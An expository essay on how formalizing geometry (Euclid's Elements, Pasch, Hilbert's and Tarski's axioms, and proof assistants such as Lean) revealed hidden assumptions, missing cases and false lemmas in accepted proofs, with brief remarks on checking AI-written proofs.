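# What formalizing mathematics revealed about gaps in accepted proofs, and what it implies for trusting AI arguments

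## What a gap in a proof is and how formalizing exposes it

A mathematical proof is an argument that derives a statement from premises by logical steps. To formalize a proof is to rewrite it, along with its definitions and the statement it proves, in enough detail that a machine could check every step. Geometers began this kind of work with pen and paper in the nineteenth century, and computer programs now check a growing share of mathematics. In formalizing proofs, people found that some that readers had accepted for decades, or for many centuries in Euclid's case, relied on unstated assumptions, skipped cases, or used false lemmas (intermediate results used to prove a theorem). Many of the theorems were still true, but some were false.

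The record has a new use now that AI systems write many proofs and other arguments. Coretto (2026), in *Statistical Theory in the Age of Machine-Assisted Mathematics*, asks who will read the hypotheses of a theorem once AI writes the proof and a machine checks it. This raises the more general question of how believing an argument because it is persuasive differs from believing it because it has been checked.

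### Informal proofs, formal proofs and models

Nearly all published proofs are informal. They are written in prose for human readers and omit steps that the author trusts the reader to supply. According to *A New Style of Proof for Mathematics* (2018), proofs in this traditional style may also contain ambiguous terms, unstated assumptions and logical gaps, which the reader has to fix. A formal proof starts from axioms, which are statements that a theory takes as given, and every later line follows from earlier ones by a stated rule of logic. A gap is a step that does not follow from what the author has stated or proved, whether or not the conclusion is true. The cause is often a hidden assumption, which is a premise that the proof uses without stating it.

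Logicians use models to show that a gap in a proof cannot be filled from the axioms at hand. A model of some axioms is a structure in which all of them are true. Anything that follows logically from the axioms is also true in every model, whatever "point" and "line" stand for in it. So if a statement is false in some model of the axioms, it cannot be proved from them. A statement that the axioms neither prove nor refute is independent of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frege-Hilbert Controversy* credits David Hilbert's 1899 book on geometry with the first clear and systematic use of this method, though it has older roots in the long dispute over Euclid's parallel postulate. In the fifth century, Proclus thought he had proved that postulate from the others. Lee's textbook chapter *Euclid* identifies his hidden assumption that parallel lines stay the same distance apart,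 which is equivalent to the postulate he was trying to prove.

### Euclid's first proposition

Euclid's *Elements*, from around 300 BCE, has five postulates. In modern words, the first three are that one can join any two points by a straight segment, extend any segment, and draw a circle with any centre through any given point. The fourth is that all right angles are equal. The fifth is that if a line crosses two others so that the interior angles on one side add up to less than two right angles, those two lines meet on that side. Euclid adds five "common notions" about magnitudes, including that things equal to the same thing are equal to one another.

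Proposition I.1 constructs an equilateral triangle on a given segment AB. Draw the circle with centre A through B, and the circle with centre B through A. Let C be a point where the circles cross, and join C to A and to B. Then AC equals AB, since both are radii of the first circle, and BC equals AB, since both are radii of the second, so all three sides are equal.

Nothing on Euclid's list guarantees that the two circles meet at a point C. The parallel postulate guarantees a meeting point only for two lines. The intersection looks obvious in a drawing, so it helps to calculate it. If A is at (0, 0) and B is at (1, 0), the circles are x² + y² = 1 and (x − 1)² + y² = 1. Subtracting one equation from the other gives 2x − 1 = 0, so x = 1/2 and y² = 3/4. The circles meet at (1/2, √3/2) and at its mirror image below AB.

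*A Rational World?*, a student worksheet from Ohio State University, explores the plane that remains when every point is removed except those whose coordinates are both rational, that is, fractions of whole numbers. Two points still determine one line. Two lines that are not parallel still meet, because solving their equations takes only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, which always give rational results from rational numbers. The circle of radius 1 around (0, 0) still passes through infinitely many points, such as (3/5, 4/5), and they lie arbitrarily close together. Read literally, all five postulates are true here. But √3 is irrational, so the points (1/2, √3/2) and (1/2, −√3/2), where the two circles would meet, are missing, and the circles pass through each other without having a point in common.

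So the rational plane satisfies Euclid's stated postulates, but the proposition itself is false there, because the third corner of an equilateral triangle on that base would have to be one of the two missing points. The same is true of every other base. A triangle whose corners have rational coordinates has a rational area, and the square of each side, s², is a nonzero rational number. But an equilateral triangle of side s has area s²√3/4, which is irrational for any such s². In the ordinary plane, with all real coordinates, the postulates hold and the proposition is true. It is therefore independent of the five postulates, and no argument from them alone could have proved it.

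A further axiom repairs the proof. De Risi (2021), in *Gapless Lines and Gapless Proofs*, states it for two circles. If one circle has a point inside the other and a point outside it, the circles meet. In the example, the first circle passes through (1, 0), which is the centre of the second, and through (−1, 0), which is 2 away from that centre and so outside. By the axiom, the circles therefore meet at a point C. The proof does not need the stronger assumption that the plane has no holes. East Tennessee State University's *A Brief Critique of Euclid* describes the plane of points whose coordinates come from whole numbers by arithmetic and square roots. This plane has holes everywhere, but every construction with straightedge and compass works in it.

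The rational plane shows only that Euclid's own list of assumptions is not enough. Beeson (2021) points out in *Euclid after Computer Proof-Checking* that Hilbert's axioms, and those Alfred Tarski presented in the 1920s, include the assumption that one can copy any length along any line. The rational plane does not satisfy this assumption, because the diagonal of a unit square has length √2 and the plane has no point (√2, 0) to mark that length off on the axis.

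According to De Risi, nobody noticed the gap in Euclid's proof of I.1 until Oronce Fine added an axiom about lines meeting circles in 1532. De Risi also argues that Greek geometers drew certain inferences from the diagram, under rules that may have been strict enough to answer the objections of their own time. Lee likewise thinks the modern standard would have meant nothing to them. That seems right. Whether a step is a gap depends on which axioms and kinds of inference people have agreed to allow, and I.1 has a gap by the modern standard, under which only stated axioms count.

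The same short proof has another, milder gap. A triangle's three corners must not lie on one line, and Euclid never shows that A, B and C don't. Beeson, Narboux and Wiedijk (2018), in *Proof-checking Euclid*, had to fill this gap when they formalized Book I. If the three points did lie on a line, one would be between the other two and a part would equal the whole. To rule this out, they needed the fact that AB is never equal to AC when B lies between A and C before they could reach I.1.

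### What a proof assistant does with such a step

A proof assistant is software that checks formal proofs written in it by people or AI systems. Well-known examples are Lean, Rocq (formerly Coq), Isabelle and HOL Light. The user writes a formal statement, which is the theorem in the program's exact language, and then a proof. A small part of the software, the kernel, accepts or rejects that proof. Much of the remaining code searches for proofs and fills in routine steps. Nobody has to trust this code because, as *Formal verification of the S-two AIR* (2026) explains, the kernel rejects any invalid proof it produces. Users also draw on libraries of results that the kernel has already checked, the largest of which is Lean's Mathlib.

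Suppose someone types Euclid's proof into Lean with his postulates as the only geometric axioms. Where Euclid mentions the point at which the circles cut one another, the user must prove that some point lies on both circles, without appealing to a diagram. The rational plane shows that the postulates don't imply this. The user can instead add the point's existence as an axiom or a named hypothesis, which anyone who reads the theorem can see, or write "sorry", the keyword that lets a Lean proof continue past an unproved step. A command described in *Validating a Lean Proof*, part of The Lean Language Reference, lists every axiom behind a theorem, including a placeholder if the proof relies on "sorry".

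Modern proofs leave out larger steps, and formalizing breaks these into parts in the same way. Coretto gives the example of the phrase "by dominated convergence", which refers to a theorem about when the integrals of a sequence of functions converge to the integral of the limit. To apply the theorem in Lean, a user must supply four things: a proof that each function is measurable, a dominating function with a proof that its integral is finite, a proof that each function in the sequence is bounded by it in absolute value almost everywhere, and a proof that the sequence converges almost everywhere. If one is missing, the error message identifies it.

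Formalizing can still miss a gap. Lean treats all proofs of the same statement as interchangeable, so a formal proof may use a different argument from the informal one. Mao, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Proof Prove It That Way?*, illustrate this with Euclid's I.6, which states that a triangle with two equal angles has two equal sides. One short formal proof flips the triangle over and lays it on itself. This proof is valid but uses none of Euclid's steps, so it confirms the theorem without checking his argument. This is a problem for what *A correspondence problem for mathematical proof* (2026) calls the Standard View, on which an informal proof is correct if it indicates a formal one, because someone still has to identify which formal proof corresponds to it. The kernel also doesn't check whether the formal statement means what its author intended, a limit that *From Pen-and-Paper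 to Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) stresses. Finally, a soundness bug, which is a fault in the checker itself, could let a false theorem through.

### Six kinds of fault

How a bad step affects the theorem depends on the kind of fault. Most of the faults that formalizers and other careful readers have found are of six kinds: a missing axiom, a true step left unproved, a missing case, a false lemma used to prove a true theorem, a false theorem, and an ambiguous definition.

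In I.1, Euclid assumes that the two circles meet, but he has no axiom that guarantees it. A gap is less serious when the missing step can be proved from what he already has. In proving I.47, the Pythagorean theorem, Euclid uses the fact that every square is a parallelogram. He defines a square by its equal sides and right angles and never proves that its opposite sides are parallel, though, as Beeson and colleagues remark, he could have.

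Beeson and colleagues also found a missing case in I.9, where Euclid bisects an angle. He marks off equal lengths on the two arms, joins the marks, builds an equilateral triangle on the segment between them, and draws a line from the corner of the angle to the new corner of the triangle. If the angle is 60 degrees, these two corners may be the same point, and then there is no line to draw. Building the triangle on the other side of the segment would avoid this, but I.1 proves only that one triangle exists and gives no choice of side. They gave up on this proof and found another, which bisects a segment first.

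A proof of a true theorem can depend on a false lemma. Mao and colleagues examined an AI-written proof of Euclid's I.5, the theorem that the base angles of an isosceles triangle are equal. The proof relied on a certain angle being a right angle, but the researchers proved in Lean that it was not. The theorem is still true, but this proof does not establish it unless someone replaces that step.

Sometimes the theorem is false as well as the proof. In 1892, W. W. Rouse Ball published a mock proof, reprinted by Lee, that every triangle has two equal sides. Let the bisector of angle A meet the perpendicular bisector of BC at O, and let the perpendiculars from O to the lines AB and AC meet them at F and G. Congruent triangles correctly give AF = AG and FB = GC. The proof then adds these lengths if O is inside the triangle and subtracts them if O is outside, and gets AB = AC either way. But when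 AB and AC are unequal, O is outside and only one of F and G lies beyond the end of its side, a case the proof never considers. If AB = 6 and AC = 4, for instance, AF and AG are both 5 and FB and GC are both 1, so AB is 5 + 1 and AC is 5 − 1.

An ambiguous definition leaves the meaning of a theorem unclear. Proposition I.7 concerns two triangles ABC and ABD on the same base, with AC = AD and BC = BD, and concludes that C and D are the same point if they lie on the same side of AB. Euclid never defines "same side", and his proof never uses the condition. Without it the proposition is false, since rotating a triangle about its base moves C to a different point at the same distances from A and B. Beeson and colleagues report that with Tarski's definition, all the propositions of Book I are true in spaces of any finite dimension.

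Rouse Ball's mock proof and Euclid's I.1 have the same weakness, because each author reads the position of a point off a drawing. Euclid's drawing was right and Rouse Ball's was wrong, but a reader couldn't tell this from the style of the arguments. A gap therefore removes a reason to believe the conclusion but is not evidence that the conclusion is false.

Most gaps can be filled. *Deep Disagreement in Mathematics* (2022) summarizes the work of the philosopher Don Fallis, who distinguishes between steps that an author worked out but chose to omit, steps that the author never checked, and inferences that fail. Later interviews with mathematicians suggested that even the steps in published proofs that nobody has ever checked are mostly harmless. Coretto found something similar when formalizing five classical results in statistics. The proofs used 32 conditions with mathematical content. The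 sources stated 22 of these and assumed 9 without stating them. The remaining one was a real gap, because the proof took a law of large numbers that holds at each fixed value of a parameter and applied it at a value that depended on the data. Statisticians had known how to repair this for decades.

Many omissions in proofs are harmless, so a reader needs a rule for which ones to report. Under the grading instructions in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026), a step is a critical gap only if the rest of the proof depends on it and a competent reader could not fill it in by standard methods. Mao and colleagues use a looser standard and count at least 52 missing steps in the first three books of Euclid, though they acknowledge that deciding how large an omission must be to count is a matter of judgment. Their total includes two wrong cross-references in the translation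 they used. Totals from projects with different rules are not comparable.

For these reasons, no single kind of evidence is enough. A counter-model such as the rational plane proves that a gap exists and that the stated axioms cannot close it. Only reports from people who repaired a gap show what the repair took. *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\* = RE* (2026), which describes how AI translated a proof from quantum complexity theory into Lean, documents 25 suspected discrepancies, three of which came from early formal versions that did not match the original paper's hypotheses. Only a count over a suitable sample can show how often accepted proofs have gaps, but people choose theorems to formalize because they are famous, useful, or instructive. Coretto likewise warns that his figures describe his five cases and not the statistical literature.

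## What Hilbert's axioms showed that Euclid had left unstated

Euclid's axioms don't guarantee that the two circles in Proposition I.1 meet, so his proof needs an additional axiom. Finding what else his list lacked required writing down every assumption his proofs use and checking whether each follows from the others. Moritz Pasch began this work in 1882, and David Hilbert published the best-known list in 1899, though it also had faults.

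### Pasch's test for a gap

Pasch's 1882 lectures dealt with projective geometry, the study of properties that a figure keeps in a perspective drawing, such as three points lying on one line. Smith, in *Definitions and Nondefinability in Geometry* (2010), considers the lectures the first completely rigorous axiomatic presentation of a geometric theory. Pasch thought of geometry as a natural science whose axioms record what people have observed in very simple diagrams, but he allowed no appeal to diagrams or to the meanings of words when deducing theorems from those axioms. A reader may picture points and lines while following a deduction, but if the deduction needs the picture, Pasch wrote, "there is a gap in the proof" (translated in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nineteenth Century Geometry*). He added that if no change to the argument removes the gap, the premises are too weak.

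In practice, this means replacing "point", "circle" and "between" with nonsense words and checking whether each line still follows from the earlier ones. The test has to cover words as well as drawings because a familiar word brings to mind facts that a reader can use as premises without noticing. Detlefsen discusses this danger in *Abstraction, Axiomatization and Rigor* and finds a similar demand in J. H. Lambert's work on parallels, published in 1786.

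Pasch also found that Euclid had assumed, without stating it, that a line entering a triangle through one side leaves through another. More precisely, let A, B and C be three points not on one line, and take a line in their plane that passes through none of them. If it crosses the segment AB, it also crosses AC or BC.

Pasch's axiom justifies speaking of the two "sides" of a line. Two points are on the same side if the segment between them does not cross the line. If A and C are on the same side, and C and B are too, then A and B must also be on the same side, because a line that crossed AB would have to cross AC or CB.

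Euclid's proof of I.16, which states that an exterior angle of a triangle is greater than either of the opposite interior angles, relies on a fact he takes from the drawing. He extends side BC of triangle ABC to D, finds the midpoint E of AC, extends BE by its own length to F, and joins F to C. Triangles ABE and CFE are congruent, so angle ECF equals the angle at A. He then says that angle ECD is greater than angle ECF because the whole is greater than the part. That requires F to lie inside angle ACD, which he doesn't prove. It can be proved using the fact that a line divides the plane into two sides. B and F are on opposite sides of line AC because E is between them, and B and D are on opposite sides of it because C is between them, so F and D are on the same side. A similar argument puts F and A on the same side of BC, so F is inside the angle.

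The same step fails on a globe, where the lines are great circles. Let A be the north pole, and let B and C be points on the equator a quarter of the way round from each other. All three angles of the triangle are right angles. The arc BE is also a quarter circle, so extending it by its own length takes F to the point opposite B, which is on the equator. F is now on the line CD, so the "part" is as large as the whole, and the exterior angle is no greater than the interior ones. Great circles are closed loops, so "between" has no fixed meaning for three points on one.

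### Hilbert's five groups of axioms

Hilbert begins with three kinds of things, which he calls points, lines and planes, and leaves them undefined. A proof may use only the properties that the axioms give them. Hilbert's *The Foundations of Geometry* (1950), a reprint of the 1902 English translation, has twenty axioms in five groups.

Hilbert's seven axioms of connection set the rules for which points lie on which lines and planes. Euclid's first postulate lets him draw a straight line between two points, but he doesn't state that there is only one, although his proof of I.4 depends on it. He also never states that any points exist. Hilbert requires at least two points on every line and, in every plane, at least three that don't all lie on one line.

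The five axioms of order govern the word "between". Axiom II,3 says that of any three points on a line, exactly one is between the other two, and II,5 is Pasch's axiom, as Hilbert acknowledges. Hilbert uses this group and the axioms of connection to prove that a line divides a plane into two regions and that a polygon has an inside and an outside. Euclid reads these facts off his drawings, as in I.16, or in I.10, where he bisects an angle of a triangle and assumes that the bisector meets the opposite side between its ends.

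Hilbert's single axiom on parallels says that through a point outside a line there is exactly one line in the same plane that does not meet the first. Euclid also stated a parallel postulate, but he cited it inconsistently. Avigad, Dean and Mumma (2008), in *A formal system for Euclid's Elements*, note that he invokes it in I.44 and II.10 to show that certain lines meet, but assumes such meeting points in I.42 and I.45 without citing it.

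Hilbert's six axioms of congruence replace Euclid's most criticized argument. Proposition I.4 states that two triangles are congruent if they agree in two sides and the angle between them. Euclid proves this by placing one triangle on top of the other, but none of his postulates lets him move a figure. He also cannot construct a copy of the first triangle on the second, because that would require copying an angle (I.23), and as Avigad and colleagues point out, the reasoning that leads to I.23 uses I.4.

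Hilbert assumes part of the result instead. His axiom IV,6 says that if AB, AC and the angle at A equal A′B′, A′C′ and the angle at A′, then the angles at B and C equal those at B′ and C′. He then proves that the third sides, BC and B′C′, are equal. If they were not, there would be a point D′, different from C′, on the ray from B′ through C′ with B′D′ equal to BC. Triangles ABC and A′B′D′ would then agree in two sides and the angle at B, so by IV,6 angle B′A′D′ would equal angle BAC, which equals angle B′A′C′. But by another axiom, a given angle can be laid off on a given side of a ray in only one way, so D′ and C′ would have to be the same point.

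Hilbert also removed an assumption from Euclid's list. Euclid's fourth postulate says that all right angles are equal, but Hilbert proves this from his other axioms and remarks that Euclid was wrong to assume it.

The last group, continuity, has a single axiom, named after Archimedes. Under this axiom, copies of a segment laid end to end along a line eventually pass any given point. Euclid's theory of proportion relies on this assumption, which he includes in his definition of when two magnitudes have a ratio. Hilbert develops a theory of proportion without it. The axiom does not guarantee that circles intersect where Euclid assumes they do.

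### Proving that an axiom is needed

Hilbert showed that IV,6 is not superfluous. The other axioms do not imply I.4, so Euclid could not have proved it from them by a less awkward route. Hilbert showed this by building a model in which the words "point", "line", "between" and "congruent" have meanings in terms of numbers, so that each axiom becomes a statement of arithmetic. He chose these meanings so that IV,6 became false and the other axioms stayed true. IV,6 therefore does not follow from the others, just as the rational plane showed that I.1 does not follow from Euclid's postulates.

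For IV,6, Hilbert keeps the ordinary points, lines, order and angles and changes only the lengths. If the ends of a segment in a plane differ by p horizontally and q vertically, its ordinary length is √(p² + q²), and Hilbert gives it the length √((p + q)² + q²). This is the ordinary length the segment would have if every horizontal line were first shifted sideways by its height.

The other axioms still hold. Along any one line, the new length is a fixed multiple of the ordinary length, so one can still copy a segment onto any ray in exactly one way, the lengths of adjoining segments still add, and the axiom of Archimedes remains true. Angles are unchanged, so the axioms about copying and comparing them also hold.

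Let O be (0, 0), A be (1, 0), B be (0, 1) and C be (1/2, 1/2). The triangles OCA and OCB share the side OC, and both have a right angle at C. For CA, p is 1/2 and q is −1/2, so the new length is √(0 + 1/4) = 1/2, and CB has the same length. The triangles therefore agree in two sides and the included angle, as I.4 requires, but the new length of OA is 1 and that of OB is √2.

This example breaks I.4 but not IV,6, whose conclusion concerns only angles. Hilbert says that a counterexample to IV,6 is not hard to find, and one is the triangle with corners O, A and H = (0, 1/√2). OA and OH both have the new length 1, so the triangle is isosceles, but its angles at A and H are about 35 and 55 degrees. IV,6 would make these angles equal if applied to the triangle and the same triangle with A and H exchanged. I.5, the theorem that the base angles of an isosceles triangle are equal, therefore also fails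 in this model.

Therefore, no argument from the remaining axioms could have proved I.4. When Euclid lays one triangle on another, he assumes that a figure keeps its lengths and angles as it moves, but in Hilbert's model turning a segment can change its length.

Gottlob Frege rejected this kind of proof. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he held that an axiom is a thought about real points and lengths. Giving the word "length" a new meaning produces a different thought, and whether that thought is true has no bearing on what follows from the first. Hilbert replied that a theory is only a framework of relations, and that its "points" could be love, law and chimney-sweeps as long as the axioms hold of them. Frege was right that someone who analyses what length is might find further premises from which I.4 follows. But by Pasch's standard those premises would then belong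 on the list of axioms, and Hilbert's result is about what follows from a given list.

The result assumes that the arithmetic used to build the model is free of contradictions. Eder and Schiemer, in *Hilbert, Duality, and the Geometrical Roots of Model Theory*, doubt that Hilbert thought of his constructions as models in the modern sense, though this affects the history more than the proofs.

### Why the isosceles proof looks right

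Rouse Ball's mock proof that every triangle has two equal sides fails at a step that depends on the axioms of order. In triangle ABC, the bisector of angle A meets the perpendicular bisector of BC at O, and the perpendiculars from O to AB and AC have feet F and G. The proof adds AF to FB and AG to GC to get AB and AC. Hilbert's axiom for adding segments allows this only if F is between A and B and G is between A and C. The usual drawing puts O inside the triangle and F and G between those endpoints, so a reader who trusts it doesn't notice that the positions of F and G need proof.

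Pasch's axiom shows where F and G really lie. Suppose that AB and AC are unequal. Both bisectors pass through the middle of the arc BC on the circle through A, B and C, so O is on that circle. By the Simson line theorem, the perpendiculars from O to the three sides, extended where necessary, meet them at three points on one line. These points are F, G and the midpoint M of BC. The line passes through no corner of the triangle and crosses BC at M, so by Pasch's axiom it must also cross side AB or side AC. It cannot cross both. Since it meets line AB only at F and line AC only at G, exactly one of these two points lies within its side.

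An accurate drawing would reveal this, but not always clearly. F and G miss the corners B and C by half the difference between AB and AC, a gap that is easy to overlook when those sides are nearly equal. According to Smith, Hilbert remarked in 1897/98 that closely imitating Euclid's reasoning about the sides of a line can lead to nonsense.

### Faults in Hilbert's own list

Hilbert wrote that none of his axioms follows from the rest, but he printed no proof of this for the axioms of order. He said it was easy to show that these axioms are independent of one another and referred readers to his lecture notes. In 1902 the American mathematician E. H. Moore proved that one of them, II,4, follows from the axioms of connection and the other axioms of order. The English translation published that year cites Moore's article in a footnote about independence but leaves Hilbert's claim in the text.

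II,4 says that one can always label four points on a line A, B, C and D so that they come in that order. The main step in proving it is to show that if B is between A and C, and C is between B and D, then C is between A and D. Draw a second line m through C, choose another point P on m, and extend PB beyond B to a point E. Then m crosses neither AB nor BE, because it meets those two lines only at C and P, which are outside the segments. Pasch's axiom now applies three times:

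- In triangle ABE, m misses AB and BE, so it misses AE.
- In triangle BDE, m crosses BD at C and misses BE, so it crosses DE.
- In triangle ADE, m crosses DE and misses AE, so it crosses AD.

It can cross AD only at C, so C is between A and D. Similar arguments give the rest of II,4.

The axiom of parallels was also stronger than necessary. Hilbert proves from the other groups of axioms that at least one parallel exists, and the version in *Hilbert's Axioms for Euclidean Geometry*, which follows a later edition, assumes only that there is at most one. The redundancy does no harm to the theorems, since a redundant axiom cannot make anything new provable, but it does make the claim of independence false.

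The first edition also lacked something. To show that his axioms are consistent, Hilbert describes a plane whose coordinates are the numbers obtained from 1 by arithmetic and the operation √(1 + ω²), where ω is any number already obtained. All his axioms for the plane hold there. The coordinates include √2 = √(1 + 1²) and therefore √3 = √(1 + (√2)²), so every segment is the base of an equilateral triangle, as I.1 states.

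But I.22, which states that three lengths form a triangle if any two together exceed the third, is false in this plane. A counterexample is the lengths 1, 1 and 2√2 − 2, which is about 0.83. If the last is the base, the third corner must lie above its midpoint at a height y, where y² = 1 − (√2 − 1)² = 2√2 − 2. Every number in Hilbert's collection stays real if one replaces √2 by −√2 throughout its construction, because 1 + ω² is never negative when ω is real. The same replacement turns y² into −2√2 − 2, which is negative, so y is not in the collection and the triangle does not exist in this plane. Euclid's proof of I.22, like his proof of I.1, relies on two circles meeting, and the axioms of the first edition do not imply that the circles in I.22 always meet.

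Hilbert soon added an axiom of completeness, which states that no points, lines or planes can be added to the system without making one of the other axioms false. This excludes the small plane, which can be enlarged to the plane with all real coordinates. A translator's note places the axiom's first appearance in the French translation, while the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy dates it to the second edition. With it, the axioms describe a single structure, whatever its elements are called. Hilbert conceded that the axiom is not purely geometrical and did not use it in the rest of the book. For I.22, an axiom stating when two circles meet would have been enough.

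### Whether Euclid was careless

For some two thousand years, mathematicians in different cultures read and wrote proofs in Euclid's style with little dispute over which steps were correct. Avigad and colleagues argue that this would be strange if using a diagram had meant trusting one's eyes. They build on the philosopher Ken Manders, who divided the claims in Euclid's proofs into two kinds. Co-exact claims, such as that a point is inside a circle or that one angle contains another, stay true when the drawing is slightly distorted. Exact claims, such as that two lengths are equal, do not. Manders observed that Euclid takes only co-exact claims from the diagram and always justifies exact ones in the text. This fits how early versions of the diagrams were drawn. They often show a rectangle or even a square where the theorem is about any parallelogram, which would have misled readers who took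 lengths and angles from the drawing.

The distinction alone does not make diagrams safe, because the claim that ruins the isosceles proof, "F is between A and B", is itself co-exact. In their formal system E, Avigad and colleagues therefore also require that a proof take from the diagram only what follows directly from how it was constructed. Suppose that c and d are on opposite sides of the line through a and b, and that the line cd crosses it at e. Any drawing will show e between c and d, and many will also show it between a and b. E permits the first inference but blocks the second, because nothing in the construction determines where e lies relative to a and b. It would block the isosceles proof for the same reason.

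In the formal system E, the proof of I.1 is almost word for word Euclid's. E has a rule that two circles cross if each passes through a point inside the other, and in I.1 each passes through the other's centre. E also has a rule for laying one triangle on another. A proof may assume the copy exists to draw conclusions about objects already in the diagram, but it may not use the copy to construct anything new. This explains how Euclid could lay one triangle on another in I.4 and still prove later that one can copy an angle.

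"A Formal System for Euclid's *Elements*" proves that, leaving areas aside, E can prove a statement of its restricted form exactly when the statement is true in every plane where straightedge and compass constructions work. These are the planes whose coordinates form an ordered number system with a square root for each nonnegative number. So E's rules never lead from true premises to a false conclusion, and they are strong enough to prove everything of this form that is true in all such planes. This is good evidence against the charge that Euclid was careless, at least in the first four books, which E models.

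However, Euclid does not always meet E's standard. In I.2, his construction requires a certain point to be inside a certain circle, but he never shows that it is. I.35 states that parallelograms on the same base and between the same parallels have equal areas, but his proof covers only one of three possible arrangements. Proclus supplied missing cases for I.35 in the fifth century, and Avigad and colleagues accept that E is closer to Proclus's stricter attitude than to Euclid's.

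Their defence also does not answer the charge that Euclid left assumptions unstated. They compiled E's construction rules by listing those that Euclid seems to use in the *Elements*, and they say they have not explained why anyone should accept the rules. The rule about crossing circles is a continuity assumption that Euclid never wrote down. It is false in the rational plane, where all five of his postulates are true.

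## What Tarski's axioms showed about which assumptions geometry needs

Hilbert's first list of axioms assumed more than he needed about order and parallels and too little about circles. The logician Alfred Tarski, who lectured on geometry at the University of Warsaw in 1926–27, wanted to assume as little as possible. He and his students kept removing axioms from his list for decades. Tarski also proved that every statement in the list's language can be either proved or disproved from the axioms.

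### Points, betweenness and equal distance

The only objects in Tarski's system are points, and it has two undefined relations. B(abc) means that b is on the segment from a to c, possibly at one end. The formula ab ≡ cd means that a is as far from b as c is from d. Other concepts are defined from these relations. Three points are on one line if one of them is between the other two. The angle abc is a right angle if c is equally far from a and a′, where a′ is the point reached by extending ab beyond b by its own length. Tarski remarks in *What is Elementary Geometry?* (1959) that this is enough for textbook theorems about lines, triangles and circles, because a fixed number of points determines each such figure.

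The list below is the version in a 1983 book by Wolfram Schwabhäuser, Wanda Szmielew and Tarski. *A further simplification of Tarski's axioms of geometry* (Makarios, 2013) reproduces it. The signs ∧, ∨, ¬, → and ∃ mean "and", "or", "not", "implies" and "there is". Each axiom applies to every choice of the points it doesn't introduce with ∃.

| Axiom | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Reflexivity | ab ≡ ba | A segment is equally long in both directions. |
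| 2. Transitivity | ab ≡ pq ∧ ab ≡ rs → pq ≡ rs | Segments equal to the same segment are equal. |
| 3. Identity of distance | ab ≡ cc → a = b | Only a single point has no length. |
| 4. Segment construction | ∃x: B(qax) ∧ ax ≡ bc | One can extend qa beyond a by the length bc. |
| 5. Five segments | If B(abc), B(a′b′c′) and a ≠ b, and each of the segments ab, ad, bc and bd equals its primed counterpart, then cd ≡ c′d′ | Side-angle-side without angles (see below). |
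| 6. Identity of betweenness | B(aba) → a = b | Only a is between a and a. |
| 7. Pasch | B(apc) ∧ B(bqc) → ∃x: B(pxb) ∧ B(qxa) | Segments from two corners of a triangle to the opposite sides cross. |
| 8. Lower dimension | ∃a, b, c: ¬B(abc) ∧ ¬B(bca) ∧ ¬B(cab) | Some three points are not on one line. |
| 9. Upper dimension | p ≠ q ∧ ap ≡ aq ∧ bp ≡ bq ∧ cp ≡ cq → B(abc) ∨ B(bca) ∨ B(cab) | Points equally far from p and q are on one line. |
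| 10. Parallels | B(adt) ∧ B(bdc) ∧ a ≠ d → ∃x, y: B(abx) ∧ B(acy) ∧ B(xty) | Through a point inside an angle one can draw a segment from one side to the other. |
| 11. Continuity | If some a has B(axy) whenever φ(x) and ψ(y), then some b has B(xby) whenever φ(x) and ψ(y) | If all φ-points come before all ψ-points on a ray, some point separates them. |

Axiom 5 replaces Hilbert's axiom on congruent triangles. Take triangles abd and a′b′d′ with equal corresponding sides, and extend ab to c and a′b′ to c′ by equal amounts. The sides of abd fix its angle at b, and therefore the neighbouring angle dbc. Triangles dbc and d′b′c′ then agree in two sides and the angle between them, so by the axiom their third sides, cd and c′d′, are equal. A calculation shows how the other four lengths determine cd. If a is at (−1, 0), b at (0, 0), c at (2, 0) and d at (x, y), then ad² − bd² = 2x + 1, which fixes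 x, and cd² = 3bd² − 2ad² + 6.

To show that his axiom on triangles was independent, Hilbert had kept ordinary angles but given each segment the length it would have after a sideways shear. Tarski's axiom 5 is true in that model, because a shear keeps the points of a line in order, so betweenness and the new lengths together form an exact copy of the ordinary plane. Only the agreement between lengths and a separate notion of angle fails. Hilbert had to assume this agreement because he left the congruence of angles undefined, whereas Tarski defines it through distance. So which assumptions geometry needs depends partly on which notions one leaves undefined. Tarski still needs axiom 5, because it alone is false in a different model, cited in the 1983 book.

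### How much continuity each theorem needs

Axiom 11 is a schema, a template that gives one axiom for each choice of the formulas φ and ψ. Suppose a ray starts inside a circle. Let φ(x) mean that x is on the ray and inside the circle, and let ψ(y) mean that y is on the ray and outside the circle. The point b that separates the inside points from the outside points must be on the circle, so the ray meets the circle.

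Hilbert's continuity axioms cannot take this form, because Tarski's formulas mention only points. The axiom of Archimedes involves some whole number of copies of a segment, with no limit on the number, and the axiom of completeness concerns every possible enlargement of the system. Narboux (2023), in *Formalisation, arithmetization and automatisation of geometry*, explains that writing a completeness axiom in the proof assistant Rocq required quantifying over models of the other axioms.

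Narboux also matches each continuity assumption to the numbers that can serve as coordinates under it. The table lists each assumption, added to axioms 1–10, with an example of a figure whose existence it guarantees.

| Continuity assumption | Coordinates | Example |
|---|---|---|
| None | Sums of two squares have square roots | An equilateral triangle on any base (I.1) |
| A line through a point inside a circle meets the circle | All positive numbers have square roots | A triangle with any three suitable sides (I.22) |
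| Axiom 11 | In addition, polynomials of odd degree have roots | An angle one third as large as a given angle |
| Axiom 11 for arbitrary sets of points | All real numbers | A segment as long as a given circle's circumference |

Euclid's I.1 can be proved without an axiom about circles. If the base has length 1, a square on it has diagonal √2, and a right triangle with legs 1 and √2 has hypotenuse √3. Marking off half of √3 on the perpendicular through the midpoint of the base gives the third corner of the equilateral triangle. This argument relies on the Pythagorean theorem and therefore on the axiom of parallels. Narboux describes one formal proof of I.1 that uses the axiom of parallels without continuity, and another that uses an axiom about circles without the axiom of parallels. So different assumptions can fill the same gap. Euclid could not have used the √3 construction, because it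 requires copying a length, which he does with I.2, and his proof of I.2 uses I.1. Beeson points out that Hilbert and Tarski assume I.2 rather than prove it.

### How the list shrank

According to Makarios, the original system had twenty axioms and the schema. *Finding Proofs in Tarskian Geometry* (2016) lists six betweenness axioms from the 1948 version that later became theorems. Tarski and his students Eva Kallin and Scott Taylor derived four of them from the rest in 1956–57. The other two were still in the 1959 version, which had twelve axioms and the schema. Another student, Haragauri Gupta, made them unnecessary with his 1965 dissertation.

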